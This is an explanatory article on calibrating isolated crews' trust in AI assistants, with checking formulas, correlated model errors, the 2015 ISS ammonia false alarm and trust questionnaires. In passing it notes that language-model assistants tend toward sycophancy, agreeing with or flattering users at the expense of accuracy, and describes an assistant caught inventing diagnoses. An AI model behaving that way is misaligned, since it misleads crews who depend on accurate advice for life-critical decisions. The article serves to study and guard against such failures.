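# Trust Calibration Between Isolated Crews and Autonomous AI Teammates

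## What trust calibration means for a crew that cannot leave

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in a machine to how well the machine performs. The idea comes from research on automation in cockpits, factories and ships' bridges, where operators had to decide when to leave a task to the system and when to step in. It takes a particular form for an isolated crew, a small group that spends months with an AI assistant on a space mission, at a polar station or at sea. Such a crew cannot leave or get reinforcements, and it has only delayed or limited contact with outside experts. Those experts, such as mission control staff, are called "the ground". "Assistant" here means any automated or AI system that advises the crew or acts for it.

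Suppose a crew of four is five months into a stay on Mars when a warning shows carbon dioxide rising in the habitat. The assistant, which reads the habitat's sensors, attributes the rise to a stuck valve in the air cleaner and recommends shutting the unit down to fit a new valve. The crew has one spare. A quick repair would save them hours of bad air if the valve is stuck, but if the fault is a failing sensor, they would be shutting down a working air cleaner for nothing. They send the readings to Earth, but signals take 22 minutes each way, so even if people there need only ten minutes to think, the answer will take nearly an hour. The crew also has a hand-held gas meter in a locker, with its own sensor. Unlike asking the assistant whether it is sure, using the meter would be an independent check, meaning a test of the assistant's advice that does not use the same sensors, data or reasoning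 as the assistant.

The better the assistant is at diagnosing this sort of fault, the more the four should rely on its diagnosis. In practice, their reliance depends on what they think of the assistant and on a few other factors.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the same definition for AI. Reliance is what people do with the assistant's advice, whether they follow, check, override or ignore it.

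Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See also list workload and people's confidence in their own ability as influences, and they note that an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it. Isolation probably weakens the link between trust and reliance further. A commander may have little faith in an AI's diagnosis but follow it because the air is getting worse and nobody has a better idea, and to an observer this looks just like trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user goes along with an AI's predictions. This may matter little in a study where participants can reject the AI's advice without consequence, but it could badly mislead researchers studying a crew that has run out of alternatives.

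Calibration is the match between a crew's trust in an assistant and how well the assistant performs on the task at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that performance justifies, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Their examples of overtrust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. As an example of undertrust, they describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. None of these people were isolated as a Mars crew would be, but the *Royal Majesty* case shows that a crew can fail to notice a fault even when it has a whole day to do so.

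Trust needs to be calibrated for each kind of task, because a crew can be right about its assistant's average accuracy and still misjudge it on every task. Suppose that in a hypothetical month a crew asks its assistant 100 questions. Eighty are requests for a procedure from the manuals, and the assistant finds the right one 95 percent of the time. Twenty are about the cause of a fault that nobody has seen before, and the assistant is right 45 percent of the time. In total, it gives 76 + 9 = 85 right answers. A crew that expects 85 percent accuracy on every question underestimates the assistant by ten points on procedures, so people waste time rechecking correct lookups. The crew also overestimates it by forty points on new faults, where 11 of the 20 diagnoses are wrong.

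The average also shifts with the mix of questions. In a quiet month of 98 lookups and two new faults, the assistant would score about 94 percent and the crew would think better of it, though its skill at diagnosis had not changed. When something then breaks, every question is of the kind the assistant answers badly.

Lee and See's term for what this crew lacks is functional specificity: trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions, where the crew in the example has one opinion of the whole system. They add temporal specificity, which is trust that keeps up with changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. A crew that reroutes a coolant line on day 90 may make its assistant worse at diagnosing that line without touching the assistant, if nobody updates the drawings it works from. (An attitude is not really a percentage, of course, and treating it as one is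 a simplification that makes the arithmetic possible.)

Psychologists have names for two mistakes that poorly calibrated trust can produce. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka describes an omission error as missing a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error as following the aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. The Mars crew makes a commission error if it swaps the valve while the hand-held meter shows normal air. It makes an omission error if the habitat's sensor freezes at a normal reading, the assistant gives no warning and nobody picks up the meter. Skitka's account of commission errors includes both people who never look at the other evidence and people who look but discount it. Training should treat these cases separately, since a reminder to look doesn't help someone who has already looked. Neither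 term covers the opposite failure, in which a crew dismisses a correct warning because it has stopped believing the assistant.

Good calibration does not guarantee good results. The National Academies cite conflicting studies on whether it improves joint performance. One explanation they quote is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. A person who knows that the machine is probably wrong gains nothing if their own guess is wrong too. These findings do not come from isolated crews, but the worry seems quite relevant to them, because a crew that learned the air system from the manuals in the assistant's library may well make the same mistakes as the assistant. That is one reason checking the gas meter in the locker could be more useful than another hour of discussion. In the same chapter, the National Academies also accept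 that people may reasonably rely on a machine that does a task worse than they would, if doing so frees them for something more important.

### What isolation changes

An office worker who doubts an AI system's answer can search elsewhere, ask a colleague or try a rival product. An airline pilot has fewer options, but can radio a controller and land within hours, and the airline can collect failure reports from its whole fleet. Deep space is fundamentally different, according to *Space AI* (2025), because contact is delayed or intermittent, chances for maintenance are few and errors have serious consequences.

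The most recent detailed picture of such conditions comes from an analog mission, in which volunteers on Earth live under some of the conditions of a real mission. NASA's second CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog) mission housed four people (a commander, a flight engineer, a medical officer and a science officer) in a 158-square-metre 3D-printed habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. They stayed for 378 days, from 19 October 2025 to 31 October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2* page lists the stresses under study, including limited resources, equipment failures and 22-minute communication delays.

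Published figures for the delay vary. The host of NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), a podcast episode with recordings by the crew, gives 3 to 23 minutes each way. In the same episode, the flight engineer, James Spicer, gives 13 to 22 minutes for the mission as a whole and 22 to 30 for the period after the midpoint. A NASA researcher quoted by GMA Network put the delay at roughly 45 minutes, which is consistent with a round trip. The link also carried little data, which added to the delay caused by distance. The commander, Ross Elder, told Kluger (2026), in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*, that a single thumbs-up emoji could add four minutes. Photographs of a broken valve would presumably add more, and an expert might want several.

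The crew often could not get a second opinion in time. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, said on the podcast that the four occasionally faced a question that could not wait for mission control, so they made a decision and then told the ground. Around day 200, deciding alone became the norm for two weeks while NASA simulated the period when the Sun blocks radio signals between Earth and Mars. The crew had to rely on NASA's preplanned procedures and whatever was in the habitat. Elder remarked that in an emergency, only the four of them would be able to affect the outcome, possibly weeks before NASA learned that anything had happened. They gave up spacewalks during those two weeks to lower the risk.

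When a pump on one of the crew's pepper plants failed, they pulled out the tray and fitted a spare, but a crew that loses confidence in its assistant cannot replace it. The crew could carry a second AI model, but a model trained on similar data and fed by the same sensors may go wrong on the same cases, and its agreement with the first would then be a poor independent check.

An isolated crew has few chances to see the assistant fail, since serious new faults should be rare. An assistant that misdiagnoses one new fault in five would still get ten in a row right about one time in nine, and a crew that saw that run could reasonably think the assistant was excellent. An airline can pool the experience of thousands of flights, but an isolated crew has mostly its own, plus any pre-departure testing.

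The crew also stays the same throughout. The National Academies report that trust in a machine depends partly on what other users think of it, which people learn through reputation and gossip. In a large organisation, opinions can differ and newcomers bring fresh ones, but in a crew of four, the flight engineer's view of the fault-diagnosis software may become the whole crew's view, with no newcomers to question it. Long confinement also has its own psychological effects on judgement.

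NASA describes CHAPEA chiefly as research on people and less as a demonstration of technology, so the mission illustrates the conditions an isolated crew faces but does not test anybody's trust in an AI assistant. It also reproduces communication delay and confinement much better than danger, since the four crew members lived in Houston, near a hospital. If trust is an attitude people hold when they could come to harm, volunteers in an analog mission may not be in quite the same state of mind as a crew in danger.

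A crew may face only some of these conditions. A doctor at a polar station in midwinter, for example, may be able to get a second opinion from a surgeon over a live satellite link, even though neither the surgeon nor a rescue team can reach the patient.

### The assistants in question

The opening scene is a case of fault diagnosis. Researchers have tried a diagnostic assistant called Daphne-AT with crews in simulated missions, and language models are now candidates for the same job. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) reports a test of three language models on ten mission anomalies. Each model received a numerical description of the problem and a fixed list of options, and had to return a decision, its confidence and its reasoning. This is easier than what a crew faces, because a real fault does not come with a list that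 includes the right answer.

Scheduling assistants plan the day and issue reminders, and their mistakes usually do little harm. Medical assistants suggest a diagnosis or a treatment, so their mistakes may be serious. Conversational assistants based on language models can do any of these jobs, which makes them convenient but harder to judge. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AMAIA, which the French space agency is developing for bases on the Moon and Mars. It answers spoken or typed questions, controls lights and rovers, watches for anomalies such as rising carbon dioxide, schedules tasks, and reads heart rate and blood oxygen from the crew's smartwatches. All its core functions have to run on hardware in the habitat, with no connection to Earth.

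AMAIA's design shows why a crew can easily fail to adjust its trust to each kind of task. A small, fast classifier handles familiar requests, such as switching on a light, typically in under 200 milliseconds. If it cannot classify a request confidently, the request goes to a language model, which calls tools and uses each result to select the next step. For questions about procedures, one tool finds relevant passages in the manuals, which Baron and colleagues expect to reduce invented answers, but the manuals have no passage on a fault that nobody has seen before. The crew gets every response through the same chat window or voice, whether the system is switching on a light, looking something up in a manual or guessing about a new fault. The designers intend the model's steps to be open to inspection, which should help crew members who have time to inspect them.

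Companion robots and programs are meant to provide company and emotional support. *COSMIC* (2026) presents a design for an emotionally intelligent companion for people in extreme isolation, and contrasts it with CIMON, a robot used in space mainly for procedures and as a mobile interface. The appeal of a companion was apparent during the CHAPEA blackout, when Elder programmed a computer to read incoming messages and the state of the link aloud. Ellis, who had found the habitat eerily quiet without mission control, loved it. That program gave no advice. When a companion does, the crew can't treat its pleasant conversation as evidence that it can diagnose a valve problem. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

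Much of the research on trust concerns older and simpler machines. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes automation that repeats tasks by fixed rules from AI that handles uncertainty and new situations, and argues that research on automation is still relevant to AI. That seems right for the basic ideas, but particular numbers are less safe to carry over, because a gauge alarm with a known failure rate is much easier to judge than a model that will answer nearly any question in the same fluent tone.

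### Who has to decide

Mission planners need this knowledge first, when they decide whether to send an assistant and which tasks to give it. They also choose what equipment to send, and the crew can check the assistant's advice independently only if the necessary instruments are on board. Designers decide how the assistant shows its confidence and its reasons. Trainers decide which of its failures the crew will see before departure. During the mission, the commander has to say who may override the assistant and when two people must agree before acting on its advice, while ground controllers decide how to use limited bandwidth for reviewing past advice.

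Reviewers have a difficult job because they already know how things turned out. Suppose the Mars crew replaced the valve without using the gas meter, and the air cleared. With an assistant that is right about 45 percent of new faults, nearly half of such unchecked decisions would end just as well. To judge whether the crew's trust was justified, a reviewer has to ask what the crew knew about the assistant's record on such faults and what they could have checked in the time they had.

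## Working out how much reliance is justified, task by task

Planners can work out how much trust an assistant's performance justifies on each task before they ask the crew how they feel about it. They need to estimate how often the assistant is right, how serious a mistake would be and how good the available checks are. These estimates will be rough, but they are often good enough to decide whether a check is worth making. The methods come from decision theory and from tests of AI models on the ground. The only case here involving a crew in space is a false alarm on the International Space Station.

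### When a check is worth making

Suppose the assistant's advice is right with probability p, acting on wrong advice costs L, and a check costs c and catches a share d of wrong advice. Without the check, the crew loses (1 − p) × L on average. The check removes a share d of that loss, so it pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose the Mars crew's suspected valve fault is a familiar kind that the assistant diagnoses correctly 90 percent of the time. Acting on a wrong diagnosis would shut down the air cleaner unnecessarily and use up the only spare, which would lose the crew 100 hours of work. Two people could inspect the valve for two hours each and catch 80 percent of wrong diagnoses. The inspection would take 4 hours of crew time and save an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 hours, so it is worth doing.

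The crew could instead spend those four hours going through the logs of the habitat's carbon dioxide sensor. But the assistant used the same sensor for its diagnosis, and if the sensor is failing, its logs will mislead the crew too. If this check catches only 30 percent of wrong diagnoses, it saves 3 hours on average but takes 4, so it isn't worth doing. Checking with the hand-held gas meter takes a quarter of an hour. Even if that caught only 30 percent of wrong diagnoses, it would be worth doing as long as the assistant was wrong at least about once in 120 times.

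L is usually the hardest number to agree on, but planners can instead calculate how large L must be for the check to be worthwhile. The valve inspection is worthwhile if a wrong repair would waste more than 50 hours, and people who disagree about the exact loss may well agree that it is more than 50. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how much time AI saves, reports a break-even cost for the same reason. The value of d is often missing. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, every pilot project reports accuracy and almost none reports whether people can detect the errors. A planner who chooses an assistant on its accuracy figures therefore still lacks a value for d, which the formula needs.

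The formula also leaves out the possibility that a check wrongly rejects good advice. If the inspection wrongly rejected 5 percent of correct diagnoses, and each rejection lost 20 hours, its benefit would fall by 0.9 hours to 7.1, and the inspection would still be worth doing.

Sometimes the alternative to following the assistant is to do the task without it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a threshold for when to accept the advice. They score a correct decision as 1 and a mistake as −β, and subtract λ for the effort of solving the task oneself. A person who would be right with probability a should accept the advice if its chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + β). With β = 3 and λ = 0.2, someone who would be right 60 percent of the time should accept advice that is at least 55 percent likely to be right. A crew facing a fault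 outside its training may be right only 30 percent of the time, which puts the threshold at 25 percent. An assistant that is right about 45 percent of the time on new faults is well above that. The crew should still check its diagnosis if they can (the valve inspection would save 44 hours at that accuracy), but guessing would be worse than following the assistant.

How long to spend on a check also depends on the error rate. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn anything up. In his example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to put right if it is missed. Checking is then not worthwhile if the assistant errs less than 0.85 percent of the time. Above that rate, a well-calibrated person lets through errors at 0.85 percent however accurate the assistant is, because they check a better assistant less.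 If something like this holds for crews, a more accurate model would mainly save them time, while a faster way of checking would make them safer. This is a reason to carry instruments that speed up checking, despite their mass. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how searches go, and he found that it changes under other assumptions.

In the same model, overtrust wastes more time than undertrust. Someone who believes the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later effects of missed errors, while someone who believes it errs ten times as often loses about 7. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs. When he told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from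 none. No people took part, so this is weak evidence about crews. The model also gives every minute equal weight, although the minutes lost to undertrust could matter more in an emergency.

People already seem to do a rough version of this weighing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that users weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. If so, making a check quicker should make a tired crew more likely to do it.

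### Waiting for the ground

Asking the ground is also a check, often a very good one, but the crew has to wait for the answer. The Mars crew waits 54 minutes for an answer about the valve. Suppose that the four of them lose a tenth of an hour of work for each minute of bad air, and that preparing the data takes one hour. Asking the ground then takes 6.4 hours of work in total. If the ground is always right, its answer saves 10 hours, so asking is better than acting on the diagnosis unchecked. Inspecting the valve is slightly better still, with a net gain of 4 hours against 3.6. If the inspection supports the assistant, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong falls to about 2 percent, so also asking the ground would save only about 2 hours of work and use 6.4.

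*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy for combining an easy check with a more demanding, reliable one has two thresholds. The policy is to accept advice when the easy check makes it look very likely to be right, reject it when the check makes it look very likely to be wrong, and use the demanding check for cases in between. If dropping correct advice would lose the Mars crew 20 hours, they should act on a diagnosis that is more than about 94 percent likely to be right, drop it below 32 percent and otherwise wait for the ground. The middle range shrinks as waiting loses the crew more time, and it disappears when the loss reaches about 17 hours. There is also no middle range during a communications blackout.

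The proof assumes that the quick check gives accurate probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and puzzles. They also point out that accurate probabilities are not enough. A check that returned "90 percent" for every diagnosis could be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

A crew can often reduce the harm done by each minute of waiting, for example by putting on masks, moving to another module or running a backup air cleaner. A question that could not wait an hour might then be able to wait a day.

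### Whether a check is independent

The share of errors that a second checker catches can be far lower than its accuracy suggests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers, one accepting 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5 percent of false claims get past both, and the weaker checker exposes 90 percent of the stronger one's mistakes (d = 0.9). If their mistakes overlap completely, 5 percent get past both and the weaker checker exposes none of the stronger one's mistakes (d = 0).

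Current AI models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights on true and false statements. Under one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. At 0.26, the two checkers in the example would both accept about 2.2 percent of false claims, and the weaker one would catch 56 percent of the stronger one's mistakes. But mixing families made little difference to the more important result, the share of false claims that both models accepted. That share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent under the first method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent under a second.

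Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer, and a mission would presumably want to carry accurate models. None of these studies involved habitat faults. Still, when two assistants agree, the crew should treat that as much weaker evidence than two independent opinions. Aircraft designers have long let three or four copies of a system vote, but Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming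 in Aerospace Control*, warn that redundancy may not be the best remedy for AI, which can fail in unusual ways.

The crew can easily test a diagnosis without outside evidence by asking the assistant, in separate conversations, whether the valve is stuck and whether it is moving freely. If the assistant says yes to both, one of its answers is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the data, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. For the remaining false claims, the models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent but wrong. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

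Reading the gas meter and inspecting the valve are better checks. Experts on the ground provide an independent check only if they work from the raw readings rather than the assistant's summary of the fault, which contains only what the assistant selected.

### Rare faults and false alarms

The crew needs to know how likely the assistant's warning is to be real, which depends heavily on how rare the fault is. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* therefore includes the prior probability of failure as one input to an expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for a fault.

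Suppose a dangerous fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 readings. The assistant detects 95 percent of these faults and gives a false alarm on 2 percent of normal readings. In 100,000 readings, it detects 95 of the 100 faults and gives a false alarm on 1,998 of the 99,900 normal readings. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 percent, are real, even though it detects most faults and rarely gives a false alarm on a normal reading.

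If the assistant caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 4.8 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent. A second, independent detector with the same error rates would also help, since an alarm from both would be real about 69 percent of the time. If the second detector repeated the first one's false alarms because both read the same sensor, a double alarm would give the crew almost no new information.

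An alarm that is probably false can still justify immediate action. If ignoring a real leak would cost the equivalent of 10,000 hours and taking shelter costs 50, a 4.5 percent chance of a leak makes ignoring the alarm nine times as expensive as taking shelter. The crew should rely on such an alarm as a reason to protect themselves and be much slower to accept it as a diagnosis. (Crews that have sat through many false alarms may stop doing the first part.)

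### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

Early on 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station warned of a toxic ammonia leak. In the American part of the station, water carries heat from the equipment to ammonia, which flows through radiators outside. Only the walls of heat exchangers separate the two fluids, so a breach there could let ammonia into the cabin. In *Impacts of an Ammonia Leak on the Cabin Atmosphere*, Duchesne, Sweterlitsch and colleagues list toxic release as one of the station's three major emergencies.

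The station's software turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules, according to NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by its flight directors. The crew put on oxygen masks, gathered in the Russian part of the station, which has no ammonia system, and closed the hatch. Samantha Cristoforetti, a European Space Agency (ESA) astronaut on board, described what followed in her ESA logbook. A few minutes after the alarm, Houston said it was false, because the controllers could find no other sign of a leak and suspected a computer fault. The crew went back and was packing away the emergency equipment when Houston told them, three times, to evacuate again.

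The controllers had seen a slight rise in cabin pressure, which a real leak would cause. But CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) reported that engineers later suspected that shutting down equipment had changed the air pressure. If they were right, the response to the alarm had produced what looked like confirmation of it.

Back behind the hatch, the crew tested the air with Draeger tubes, which detect particular gases chemically, without relying on the station's computers. The air was clean, so they could take off their respirators, but the test did not cover the air on the other side.

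Engineers on the ground settled the question largely by checking whether the readings made physical sense. *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, 2015) explains their reasoning. The alarm had come from the water loop's accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in fluid volume, where the measured level had instantly jumped by 15 percent. Only a large leak could do that, but because the ammonia was at much higher pressure than the water, such a leak would have filled the tank completely. The pressure in the loop should also have jumped at the same moment, and it had not.

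NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) traced the false reading to one of the computer boxes that relay data around the station. Controllers switched the box off and on, and the reading returned to normal. Two astronauts wearing respirators then went through the hatch to test the air and found no ammonia. NASA's accounts differ on whether this was nine or ten hours after the alarm.

The false alarm still disrupted the station's cooling. Controllers on the ground had stopped an ammonia pump and lowered the pressure in one of the two external cooling loops, and engineers then had to refill the loop slowly so that very cold ammonia would not freeze the water in the heat exchangers. The loop was ready to restart four days after the alarm. But the controllers had not vented the ammonia into space, which Cristoforetti wrote would have crippled the station for a long time. Because the crew was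 safe behind a hatch, the controllers had time to find out more before doing anything irreversible.

A crew on Mars would have waited at least 44 minutes for Houston's first opinion, and the correction would have been delayed as long. Someone on board would have had to notice that the tank level and the pressure were inconsistent. An assistant might do that well if it did not accept the data from the faulty box without checking it. The station's alarm was ordinary software with a fixed trigger, so the engineers could work out exactly why it had gone off. It may be harder to work out why a language model gave a warning.

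### What a crew can learn from experience

Suppose the assistant has diagnosed five new faults and got all five right. If the crew began by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior), the best estimate of the assistant's accuracy is now (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86 percent. There is still a 5 percent chance that its true accuracy is below about 61 percent. If it had got one of the five wrong, the estimate would be about 71 percent, with a 5 percent chance that the true accuracy is below about 42 percent.

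The crew can use these estimates in the checking rule. At an estimated success rate of 86 percent, the valve inspection would take 4 hours and save about 11 on average, so it is still worth doing after five successes. The crew would need 19 successes in a row before the estimated error rate fell below 5 percent, the point at which the inspection takes as much time as it saves.

Showing that an assistant is very reliable takes far longer. To be 95 percent confident that it errs less than 1 percent of the time, a crew needs to see 299 successes in a row, because an assistant that erred exactly 1 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of such a run. A rule of thumb, which Lijo also uses, is that the number of successes needed is three divided by the error rate. A crew that meets a new fault every fortnight would take more than eleven years to see 299. In a 378-day mission it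 would see 27, and if the assistant got them all right, the crew could rule out only error rates above about 10 percent. Hobbs and Li say that civil avionics must have a catastrophic fault rate of around one in a billion. A crew could not establish a rate that low by watching an assistant during a mission.

The crew must also be careful about what it counts as a success. If the assistant diagnoses a faulty valve and the air clears after the crew swaps it, the diagnosis may still be wrong, because the swap may have restarted a stalled pump. Unless somebody confirms the cause independently, some of the assistant's apparent successes may be luck. Five faults with the same cause are also closer to one test than to five.

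Tests before departure can supply many more cases. If the assistant got 45 of 100 test faults right, five successes in space raise the estimate only from 45 to 48 percent. An increase that small is right if the test faults resemble the real ones. Planners who doubt this can give the tests less weight. If they count the 100 test faults as only 20, the same five successes raise the estimate from 45 to 56 percent. No formula can give the right discount, because it depends on how much the mission differs from the tests.

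Two differences between testing and spaceflight are good reasons to apply one. Tests include only faults that somebody thought of, while NASA's flight directors write that real failures in space are more often than not unanticipated or poorly understood at first. They had not considered the failure behind the ammonia alarm credible. The setting also differs. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can fully reproduce space conditions such as radiation, gravity and dust on Earth, and that testing in orbit is expensive and risky.

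An update can also make a crew's record of an AI's performance misleading. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how drivers receive new versions of driver-assistance software over the air, with written notes but no test of whether they understand the changes. Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars added controls and alerts through such an update, and drivers could easily ignore the instructions. If a crew receives a new model on day 200, all its experience is with the old one. The new model may be better on average but worse at handling the one fault the crew had learned to leave to the AI, so the crew should go back to checking the AI's work until it has some evidence about the new version.

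Sensors can drift with age even when the assistant stays the same. If drift doubled the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 2 to 4 percent, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 4.5 to 2.3 percent. A crew that compares the fixed sensors with a hand-held meter every week might notice the drift, as long as someone also maintains the meter.

### Setting reliance for each task

To rank the stakes, planners can start from the risk matrices that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, which combine a mishap's likelihood and severity. The standard categories need adjusting for an isolated crew. In the American military version, an injury that makes someone miss a day of work is "marginal", the second-lowest of four levels, but a hand injury could be far more serious if the patient is the only doctor within 200 million kilometres. NASA's lowest probability category covers everything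 below 20 percent, so it does not distinguish an assistant that errs one time in ten from one that errs one time in a thousand.

The table below applies the reasoning above to examples for a Mars habitat. Its entries are illustrative judgements, and a real mission would need estimates for its own equipment before basing any protocols on them.

| Task | Stakes if the assistant is wrong | Checks on board | Reliance justified |
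|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the day's schedule | Lost time, easy to reverse | The crew notices clashes during the day | Follow without checking and correct as needed |
| Finding a procedure in the manuals | Usually lost time, but damage if the procedure is for another unit | Compare the part number with the label, which takes a minute | Follow once the numbers match |
| Diagnosing a familiar fault | A wasted spare and days of work | Inspect the part or use a hand-held instrument | Take as the working diagnosis, but inspect before using up a spare |
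| Diagnosing a new fault | Possible loss of life support | Inspection, separate instruments, and the ground if time allows | Treat as one possible cause and start with steps the crew can undo |
| Warning of toxic gas | Death if the crew ignores a real leak, lost work if the alarm is false | Test the air from a safe place with equipment that has its own sensor | Take shelter at once, but leave the cause open until tests settle it |
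| Reporting that the air is normal | A slow leak or a failed sensor goes unnoticed | Regular readings with a hand-held meter | Rely on it between readings, and take them more often where harm could develop quickly |
| Calculating a drug dose | Serious injury or death, with no hospital | A second person works it out from the printed dosing table | Give the drug only if the two results agree |
| Suggesting a medical diagnosis | Harm from the wrong treatment or from delay | Examination, onboard tests, and a doctor on the ground | Use as a list of possibilities, and wait for the ground unless the patient could get worse before an answer arrives |

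## Measuring trust and reliance in a very small crew

Once planners know how much reliance each task justifies, they need to measure how much the crew trusts the assistant and how the crew uses its advice. Researchers can ask people, record their decisions, or infer trust from signals such as heart rate and brain activity. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes 30 measures of these kinds, but it concerns a single operator working with a machine. None of the studies below tested an isolated crew, and a crew of four raises statistical problems that an experiment with hundreds of volunteers avoids.

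### What a trust score means

The most cited trust questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Six are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and the last is "I am familiar with the system". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found that answers to the familiarity statement were fairly weakly related to the rest of the scale. If a crew member's familiarity rating rose from 2 to 7 because they used the assistant every day for a year, their 12-item average would rise by 0.4 points even if they trusted the assistant no more than before.

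Researchers also score the scale in different ways. Some reverse the distrust answers (a 2 becomes a 6) and average all 12, while others report separate averages for trust and distrust. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski surveyed 31 people who had tried Playbook, software for astronauts who plan their own day. The combined score was 5.94, and the separate averages were 5.40 for trust and 1.27 for distrust. Comparing the 5.94 with a trust-only score of 5.40 from another study would show a difference of about half a point where there might be none. An analyst who forgot to reverse the distrust answers would get about 3.7. The combined score is higher than the trust-only score because hardly anybody suspects a scheduling program of deceit, but that doesn't show that the program schedules well.

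Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, advise against using the combined score. They showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that worked well or badly. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the roughly −0.95 that Jian's team had reported, and a statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. McGrath and colleagues found the same two factors but still used one average, because the 12 answers were consistent with each other and the average predicted whether people intended to use a system. Both teams acknowledge that the second factor may come only from the negative wording of five statements.

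Separate trust and distrust scores seem better for a crew, whichever model is right. Suppose the medical officer has hardly used the assistant and answers 2 to every item. The flight engineer relies on it for manuals but has caught it inventing diagnoses, and averages 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. Both get a combined score of 3.67, although the medical officer needs more experience with the assistant and the flight engineer may already be well calibrated. Asking about each task separately would show the difference more directly, but this would require a modified scale that nobody has validated.

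A high trust score can also reflect a system's appeal rather than its performance. In the Playbook study, trust rose with how attractive people found the software (r = 0.69). Playbook behaved consistently throughout, so little besides its design could affect their opinion, but a crew might also give a high score to an assistant that is merely pleasant to use. Schlicker and colleagues, whom *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites, argue that most scales measure how trustworthy a system seems, and people may follow a tool they rate as untrustworthy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Skitka's experiments also found a gap between stated trust and behaviour.

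### What the crew does with the advice

Without interrupting anyone, software can log how often a crew follows, checks or overrides advice, but the records are easy to misread. Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may go along with a system because they have no time to do otherwise, and they cite some evidence that under-stimulated operators check more. A crew that checks every answer in a quiet month may therefore have spare time rather than doubts about the system. Response times are even harder to interpret. Researchers take quick acceptance of advice as a sign of trust, but also a slow reaction to an alarm, reasoning that an operator who trusted the system was not ready to step in.

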